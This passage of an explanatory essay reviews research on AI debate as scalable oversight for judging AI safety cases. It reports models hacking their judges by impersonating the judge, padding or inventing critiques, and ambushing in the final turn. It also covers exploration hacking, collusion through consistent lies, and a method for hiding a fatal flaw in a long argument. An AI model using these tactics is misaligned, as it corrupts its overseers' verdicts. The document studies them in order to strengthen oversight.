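Counting prime numbers shows why this could work on questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose the judge can test whether a single number is prime but cannot count all the primes below a billion. The advocate states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the critic picks that half. The advocate then splits it in the same way. After 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests it. The advocate can answer every challenge if the original total was right, but loses if it was wrong and the critic always picks a wrong half.

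In symbols, let H be the judge's procedure, q the question, x the advocate's argument and y the critic's reply:

- Judge alone: H(q)
- Judge and advocate: ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some argument convinces the judge
- Judge, advocate and critic: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument convinces the judge whatever the critic replies

A developer who rewards acceptance alone is using the second formula, and any argument that fools the judge satisfies it. The third is harder to satisfy with a flawed argument. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can lead an efficient judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

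Irving and colleagues tried a simple version with images of handwritten digits. A judge model that saw six random pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. An advocate for a safety case should likewise have to commit to its claims before it sees the critic's objections.

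### What the game assumes

The judge has to recognize a good refutation, and Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks also moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. The judge must also be able to trust the facts the players reveal. Neither player could lie about a pixel, but an advocate can misquote a test report, so the judge of a safety case must be able to open the report.

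The advocate and critic should be about equally strong, because a much stronger advocate could tell lies that the critic cannot refute. Using one model for both roles mostly solves this problem, though whichever speaks last may still have an advantage. The critic must also be able to find flaws in the argument, which may be infeasible if the argument is long.

Both players must be trying to win. Irving and colleagues rejected the seemingly safer option of rewarding both for honesty, because nobody can define honesty in advance and the models could collude by telling consistent lies.

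Finally, training has to reach good play and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, after which either one can win by lying again. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, a critic might never use a counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The paper's safety case, for an AI research agent that learned honesty through debate, needs evidence that the agent did not hold back in this way, and the paper says nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably.

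A developer can check for one sign of trouble by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. If the opinion is still swinging with each statement when the debate ends, the debate has not settled the question.

### Debate training on mathematics

The first clear success in training debaters was on a reading comprehension task. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories. The judge could read only the passages quoted in the arguments. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy training, in which one model argued without an opponent, did not improve it. The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, which gave the judge more evidence. There was little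 sign that the debaters' replies to each other mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on harder problems in August 2026. In the baseline condition, the model trained alone against a weaker AI judge. In the debate condition, a single Gemini model played both advocate and critic, with different instructions for each role. The advocate solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic read the solution and wrote a critique. Both could reason privately first. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed unchanged throughout, read the solution and the critique and decided whether the final answer was right.

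The judge voted eight times on each problem. The advocate's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r, so six favorable votes gave the advocate 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
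|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth, a gain of only two percentage points. After accuracy peaked, it fell in the baseline condition even as the reward rose, but with debate it stayed near the peak. This stability matters more than the gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

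To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong solutions accepted and correct ones rejected:

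MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For the regulator whose reviewers went from accepting 20% of unsound safety cases to accepting 80%, the MCC would fall from 0.69 to 0.32. Unlike the false acceptance rate, the MCC also falls when a judge starts rejecting good work, so it can help detect hacking by either player. In the experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

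The advocate trained alone began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The advocate trained in debate did not develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

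Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it depend more on what the players told it. Hacking was fastest without a critic, slower with one, and slowest when the advocate could also write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly as high as in ordinary debate with the standard judge. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal had not helped the standard judge, apparently because its verdicts were already reliable. A developer might therefore add a rebuttal when the judge knows much less than the players.

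The extra round didn't make the exchange more honest. The critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the advocate's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. But the weakened judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal.

### Why the critic had a word limit

Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney who argues against the solution whether or not it is correct. They accept even lying by the critic, because after training they keep only the advocate's first answer. They also tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it little reward.

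In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The advocate's accuracy collapsed, probably because an advocate that almost always loses gets nearly the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so training has little to reinforce. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced. At 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though accuracy remained stable.

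Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The critic can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while the advocate has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. They also suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its weaknesses. Developers could restrict the players with a word limit, but this would limit good critiques as well as bad ones. In 150 words, a critic of Larch's case could say that the tests were all in English, but it would struggle to explain why three separate safeguards might fail together.

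Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the critic did exploit the judge. A Qwen model debated mathematics problems before a weaker Llama judge. The advocate's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to write harsh, spurious critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then denounced it in the final turn, when the advocate could no longer reply.

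The advocate's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the advocate can learn as long as right solutions get more reward than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 15% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, right solutions get three times as much reward on average.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions to them, so it had little left to learn about mathematics in either role. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. The word limit may explain as much of the difference, since their critic also hacked the judge when it had no such limit.

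### What to pay a critic of safety cases

In a debate over Larch's safety case, the judge should decide whether the evidence supports the top claim. If the judge instead decided whether Larch is safe, the advocate could win with a bad argument as long as Larch happened to be safe. Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on final answers, so their accuracy figures do not measure whether debate improved the reasoning.

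The simplest reward scheme would again give the advocate r and the critic 1 − r. But a critic that gets a point for every rejection can gain more from sound cases than from unsound ones. Before any tuning, the regulator's reviewers accepted 63 of 70 sound cases and 6 of 30 unsound ones. The critic could therefore gain at most 6 more points by exposing the unsound cases they accepted, but up to 63 by getting sound ones rejected.

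If the critic learns to cast doubt on everything and halves both acceptance rates, its reward more than doubles, from 31 points to 65.5. But the likelihood ratio of acceptance is still 4.5, so an accepted case deserves no more trust than before. About 32 more sound cases are also rejected. Such a critic could keep objecting to Larch indefinitely, because there is always another language that nobody has tested.

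During training, such harshness may be tolerable if it pushes the advocate to write stronger cases. In a live review, it would delay good systems and teach reviewers to ignore the critic. A developer should test the critic on sound cases before reusing it as a reviewer's assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, without training, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge treated its statements as claims to verify.

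A developer could instead reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this on problems with known answers, keeping the advocate fixed. The critic improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or too hard to change, for the critic to learn from. To use this method on safety cases, the developer would need examples already known to be sound or unsound.

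Another option is to penalize bad objections. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish statements that the other player exposes as misleading. Suppose the critic gains 1 point for an objection that the judge upholds and loses k points for one that the advocate refutes. If an objection has probability p of succeeding, its expected score is p − k(1 − p), so the critic should object only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. A high penalty discourages nitpicking but could also silence a critic with a 40% chance of being right about a fatal flaw. Weighting the reward by the severity of the flaw would help, if the judge can rate severity reliably.

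*RLAC* (2025) describes a scheme that relies less on persuasion. The critic picks one criterion that it predicts the advocate's output will fail, an outside validator checks whether the output meets it, and the result determines both rewards. A critic of Larch's case might predict that the filter will fail on requests in French, and an automated test would check this. The scheme suits objections that a test can settle, but it would not help with a dispute over whether the three subclaims cover every route to a chemical weapon.

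The second player can also estimate probabilities instead of attacking. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the advocate breaks its claim into subclaims, and the second player, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a version of this game with reading comprehension questions, starting from a language model with about a billion parameters. They trained the estimator for calibration and rewarded the advocate for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged. The models settled into degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Stronger models might do better, but the result shows that a theoretically sound reward does not guarantee good play.

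It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated debate training by selecting the best of many solutions and critiques on 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking in programming and proofs, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference to the advocate's accuracy. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that did not train alongside the advocate brought no improvement over the baseline. The Arcadia experiment may also miss some effects of training, because selection on single questions cannot reveal tricks that a model would learn across many questions. Still, an untrained critic is a sensible first choice for safety cases, because it has had no chance to adapt to the judge.

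### Checking the result without an answer key

Debate training can run without known answers, but Kenton and colleagues needed the answers to tell that it had worked. A developer using it on safety cases would need another way to tell.

Hacking would be harder to avoid because few safety cases are available. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model alone on a fifth of the problems, its accuracy on new problems was worse. They concluded that tricks for convincing a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. An advocate trained on a few dozen safety cases might similarly learn more about how to convince the judge than about safety.

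Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing debate with an idealized process that would follow every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess each line of argument. Running this process would be impractical, so they look for a mathematical proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. They also recommend trial debates on questions with known answers and, on other questions, checks for known human biases. But good results in mathematics might not carry over, and judges may have biases that nobody has identified.

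Kenton and colleagues suggest treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, which takes no part in training, as a stand-in for the truth. This is easy, but the stronger judge may share some of the weaker one's errors. Testing the weaker judge on safety cases with deliberately planted flaws, and on cases that experts have carefully checked and found sound, would provide a partial check. The advocate is probably hacking the judge if the judge accepts more of the flawed cases as training proceeds, and the critic probably is if the judge accepts fewer of the sound ones.

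## Whether judges decide better after hearing both sides

A regulator reviewing a finished safety case isn't training a model, but it can still have an AI critic attack the case and give its reviewers the critique. Researchers have tested whether judges decide better after hearing both sides, using problems with known answers instead of safety cases. Most of these tests compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed.

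### Judges who cannot see the evidence

Debate works best when the judge lacks the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models with access to a science-fiction story argue over a two-choice question about it before judges who could not read it. Judges were more accurate after debates, in which two models defended opposite answers, than after consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single model. Human judges were more accurate than AI judges in both formats.

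*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultants in such experiments had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In an earlier experiment of this kind, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant passages, which an opponent could have quoted.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate with judges who could see the whole problem. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller than in earlier work where judges could not, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from getting evidence to the judge rather than helping the judge weigh it.

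A safety reviewer is somewhere in between, because the company usually hands over its documents, but a reviewer with a month and 400 supporting documents will not read most of them closely. A critic who points to the page that lists the attackers' languages helps this reviewer in the same way that a debater's quotation helped Khan and colleagues' judges.

### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

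Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can see the whole problem. An advocate model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. Neither model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in the earlier experiments. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

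The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1 because a judge who accepts every solution can still have high accuracy. For right solutions, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of right solutions accepted, FP the number of wrong ones accepted and FN the number of right ones rejected. The formula for wrong solutions replaces TP with the number of wrong solutions rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 74% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of 43%.

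Debate helped in three of the five model pairings. The false acceptance rates and likelihood ratios below were calculated from the published error counts. They are approximate because the consultancy and debate runs did not cover exactly the same solutions.

| Advocate and critic / judge | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | False acceptance rate, consultancy → debate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
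|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 49% → 22% | 2.0 → 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 1.6 → 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | None significant | 42% → 42% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | None significant | 38% → 43% | 2.2 → 2.1 |

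In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted far fewer wrong solutions after debate and did not reject more correct ones. A safety regulator would want this kind of improvement, although Opus 4.5 still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic told it. Neither was true in the other two pairings. The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and note whether the judge had done any work of its own. Judges in the successful pairings had done so in at least 91% of the debates sampled. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, so it may have treated the second opinion as a substitute for checking.

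In one debate, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was 0. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of test results that credited the program with a special rule for 0 that it did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a successful debate, the critic objected that a program's lower limit was too low. The judge worked out a test that neither model had run, and the test exposed the error.

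The experiment covered only five pairings, and both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful ones, so it can't show which condition matters more. No human checked Claude's reading of the verdicts, but a few misreadings couldn't explain the gap between 82% and 31%.

On the puzzles, at least 89% of false acceptances in the sample came from judges who checked the solution against the advocate's rule without testing the rule itself. A safety reviewer makes the same mistake by recounting how many of the 2,000 attacks got past Larch's filter without asking who chose the attacks.

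In the successful pairings, further argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with those who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the larger Qwen models, the short version cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for the full debate. Rebuttals may still be useful in training, which this experiment did not test.

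A better judge gains less from a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge with a model as large as the advocate, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better without a critic. The lead also fell to 7.3 points when they kept the original judge but simplified its instructions. Those instructions had told the judge to distrust the advocate's defense and do its own checks. It sometimes responded by inventing bugs in programs that both other models had correctly accepted, so telling a reviewer to be skeptical apparently doesn't replace giving it something specific to check.

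### Human judges and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct judges who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterward. About half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

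Carro and colleagues found that human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% after hearing both sides. They recruited 507 people but divided them among five conditions, so this result comes from only about 90 of them. Consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, made people more confident but no more accurate. Their scores went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Judges who heard a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They had also started with lower scores than the consultancy group. The nine-point difference in final scores could easily be chance in samples this small, so the evidence that debate corrects mistaken judges is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy.

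More confident people were right more often. Among all those who had heard a debate, 61% chose the true statement, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open-weight model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had little to learn from debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a right answer.

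Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had found that accuracy fell both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when the judge and debaters were the same model. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, because they still benefited from debate although the capability gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. An AI judge may therefore not respond to a critic as a regulator's human reviewers do.

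### Juries

If a debater can learn one judge's weaknesses, several judges may be harder to fool. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which Carro and colleagues summarize, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, also treats such errors as a weak point of debate.

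The kind of error matters, as simple arithmetic shows. If each juror is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Each juror is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% |

A jury does better than its individual members on claims that most people judge correctly and worse on claims that most people get wrong. A dishonest debater has a strong incentive to steer the argument toward the second kind. Making the jury more diverse helps only if it adds enough jurors who don't share the error.

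Carro and colleagues combined the answers that human judges gave after debates. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterward did not improve accuracy. A regulator can use confidence-weighted voting by having each reviewer record a verdict and a confidence score before the reviewers talk to each other.

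Weighted voting didn't significantly help AI panels. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 52.5% to 55.3% accuracy, and seven copies did not do significantly better. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. The researchers had told some copies beforehand to believe true things and others to believe false ones, so these scores partly measure how persistently a model follows instructions. But *SLMJury* (2026) reported a similar result without planted beliefs. Its best panel of three AI judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

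AI panels that mixed models did better. When seven judges drawn from five models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

### Biased presentation

A jury does not protect against a trick that works on most people. Liu and colleagues looked for such tricks in debates about four detective stories, in which one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 human judges had not read the story and saw only the six speeches. They moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side using rhetorical tricks.

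The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four human weaknesses: clinging to the first information received, preferring longer answers, trusting jargon and overlooking fallacies. The 95% confidence interval for the overall shift was 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself, so a regulator can't tell from this experiment which trick to guard against.

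The average also overstates the effect of an ordinary attempt at persuasion, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it. But a developer who picks the draft that an AI reviewer likes best does much the same filtering. Only one side used tricks in each debate, so it is unknown whether the tricks would cancel out if both sides used them.

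Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because the order never changed within a story. Two stories used one order and two used the other, and one pair may have been easier to judge.

Only 30% of the judges identified the side with the rewritten speeches. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. These are correlations, and perhaps the better judges simply notice more. Still, a regulator loses little by asking each reviewer to name the piece of evidence that decided their verdict.

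### Looking for the point of disagreement together

Some of these problems might disappear if the models stopped trying to win. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look together for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step that caused it. After each exchange, either model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Weak AI judges then chose an answer. The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the models initially disagreed and one was right.

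| What the judge read besides the question | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two one-sided arguments written independently | 57.0% |
| A joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

The joint search beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its average lead was 21.3 points with one pair of models and 4.3 with the other. Two independent arguments also beat debate, so much of the joint search's 13-point overall lead may reflect how poorly debate worked for these judges. The stronger model in each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions by itself, so a judge who always sided with it would have done slightly better than with any of the methods.

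The judges added very little. The two debating models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. When the shared answer was wrong, the judge almost never caught it. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate, probably because they could follow the arguments.

Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and reason reliably. A model trained to win acceptance for safety cases may be neither honest nor reliable, and a critic that is free to adopt the advocate's view could end up arguing for it too. Finding the crux is still useful if the reviewers settle it themselves. Larch's advocate and critic might agree that their dispute depends on whether the filter can translate slang, and the reviewers could then order a test of that.

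### A check to run before relying on a critic

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small set of problems with known answers before using it. A safety regulator could adapt their check as follows:

1. Collect short arguments from earlier safety cases that experts have established to be sound or unsound, in roughly equal numbers.
2. Have one group of reviewers accept or reject each argument without a critic.
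3. Have the critic do the same, and compare its false acceptances and false rejections with those of the reviewers.
4. Have a second group of reviewers judge the arguments with the critic's comments, and record which evidence they open.
5. Slip a few false objections into those comments to see whether the reviewers notice.

The critic is worth using if it judges the arguments better than unaided reviewers do, and if reviewers who see its critiques accept fewer unsound arguments without rejecting many more sound ones. If these reviewers repeat the critic's false objections, they are trusting the critic instead of checking it. They may need more time, better access to the evidence, or critiques that always include a test they can run.

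A small set of test arguments will reveal only large differences. If reviewers accept 10 of 20 unsound arguments, the actual rate at which they accept unsound arguments could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The regulator should also repeat the check whenever it changes the critic, since the two Qwen pairings gave opposite results on the same kind of problem.

### What safety cases have that these tasks lack

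Safety reviewers usually have more time and expertise than these judges, and they can often order a new test. But the claims in a safety case are seldom as clear as a programming task. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the programs that had failed a benchmark's tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the benchmark. In an audit, they flagged 646 of its 1,140 problems, most often because the wording had more than one reasonable reading. "Unacceptable risk" has many more reasonable readings, so a regulator has to define it before a critic or a judge can apply it consistently.

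A safety case also has to reach its conclusion by sound reasoning, while most of these judges only had to pick the right answer. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their main experiment for a related reason. In a trial debate, the advocate reached the right number, and the critic approved the solution without verifying the step the whole solution depended on. Graded against an answer key, that would count as a success, but in a safety case it would be a false acceptance.

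A judge can also reread a 600-word debate several times, whereas a safety case may run to 500 pages. And a safety case can be unsound even if each claim in it is true. Each of Larch's three safeguards could work as described, but the case would still be unsound if one event, such as the theft of an employee's password, could disable all three.

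## Long arguments whose flaws nobody can locate

Reviewers can act on an objection that names something to check, such as the language of the attacks on Larch's filter. But a critic may have good reason to think a safety case is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Researchers call an argument obfuscated if it contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. Asking the author to reveal the flaw wouldn't help if the author can't find it either.

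### The physics debates

The problem appeared in experiments with people instead of models. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics puzzles involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had answered at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help.

Dishonest debaters had many tricks at first, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use a vague word and later give it whatever meaning was convenient. Under one new rule, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to explain the word, so a change of meaning would appear as a contradiction.

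A dishonest debater could often build a long argument out of plausible steps, with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The researchers found no rule against this remaining trick, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, it was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

The method works even if the author doesn't know where the error will end up. Suppose the false conclusion is that Larch is safe. The author picks a relevant statement that has about a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

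1. The filter translates slang correctly.
2. If the filter translates slang correctly, Larch is safe.

Together these imply that Larch is safe, so at least one is false. If the filter translates slang correctly, the second claim is false. If it doesn't, the first claim is false, and by the rules of logic the second counts as true because its condition fails. The author then defends each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. Every round doubles the number of claims but leaves exactly one of them false. After nine rounds there are 512 claims, and each has a 1 in 512 chance of being the false one.

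An AI advocate could arrive at such arguments without planning to. If its training penalizes flaws that a critic can point to, it will favor arguments in which the critic can't point to any, whether they are sound or obfuscated.

The evidence for the problem is a set of worked examples. The researchers had not measured a success rate or systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The errors in the Nimrod safety case were much easier to find, because looking inside the equipment bay would have revealed them. Obfuscation therefore probably explains few past failures of safety cases. Obfuscation could become more common now that a model can write hundreds of consistent, plausible claims in minutes.

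### "There is an error somewhere"

An honest critic can truthfully tell the judge that an obfuscated argument contains an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic can make the same objection to a sound argument. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one side defends and the other disputes, and nearly every step that gets checked is correct. If critics raise the objection equally often against sound and unsound arguments, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's mind.

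Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, even though finding its factors might take an infeasible amount of computing. The honest debater cites the test and a proof that it is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some point and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which. The dishonest debater replies that the proof of the test's reliability must contain an error too.

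The judge can resolve this particular dispute because checking a proof about the test is much easier than factoring the number. If the proof had an error, the dishonest debater should be able to point to it. The researchers saw no such clear difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and one error could undermine them. Two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. An expert may feel that an argument takes a suspiciously messy route, but this feeling comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a judge.

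Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust, meaning it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

### A safety case with 400 subclaims

Suppose a successor to Larch has a safety case with 400 subclaims, and the top claim fails if any one of them is false. Real safety cases can be this large. Yu and colleagues mention one for air traffic control that has nearly 400 supporting documents.

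If one of a safety case's 400 subclaims is false, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. A sound case always passes this check and the flawed one passes 95% of the time, so passing favors soundness by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. The reviewer would have to check 380 subclaims to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

High confidence in each subclaim doesn't justify high confidence in the whole case. If each subclaim independently has a 99.5% chance of being true, the chance that all 400 are true is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking 20 and finding them all true raises this only to 15%. For a 90% chance that the whole case holds, each subclaim would need a 99.97% chance of being true, and few people can reliably tell 99.5% from 99.97%.

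Random checks work much better on a case that tolerates errors. If the top claim fails only when at least 40 of the 400 subclaims are false, a reviewer who checks 20 has at least an 88% chance of finding a false one when the top claim fails. Real systems usually have backups and margins, and many supporting documents are only background, so 13% is not an estimate for air traffic control. Subclaims that depend on the same test or the same expert also tend to be true or false together, so all of them are more likely to be true.

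An AI reviewer could read all 400 subclaims instead of a sample. If it flagged 70% of false subclaims and 1% of true ones, it would have a 70% chance of flagging the real flaw and would raise about four false alarms. People could easily follow up that many flags. Barnes and Christiano agree that debate is unnecessary when there is enough computing power to check every step. But reading a subclaim often doesn't show whether it is true. Someone may have to run a test or follow another long argument that supports the subclaim, and that argument can also have a flaw that nobody can locate.

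A judge would need to read little of a debate if the critic always knew where the flaw was. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the debate or from the problem itself, to reach the right verdict. In the paper's method, the advocate writes out every step of a computation and the critic points to a wrong one. For a computation of s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step the critic means and 3 more to check it, so 512 steps require 9 + 3 = 12 bits. For an input of a million bits, the paper puts the total at around 20.

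These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. No matter how little the judge would have to read to check a single step, an obfuscated argument defeats the method because the critic doesn't know which step to point to.

### Betting on probabilities

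*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. The advocate becomes a "prover" and the critic an "estimator," who only states how likely each claim is. The prover then has to find a fault in the estimator's probabilities. The game runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small opening reward if the estimator's probability favors its answer.
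2. The prover bets that this probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims, with a fixed rule for combining them, such as "all must hold."
3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims and for every combination of them.
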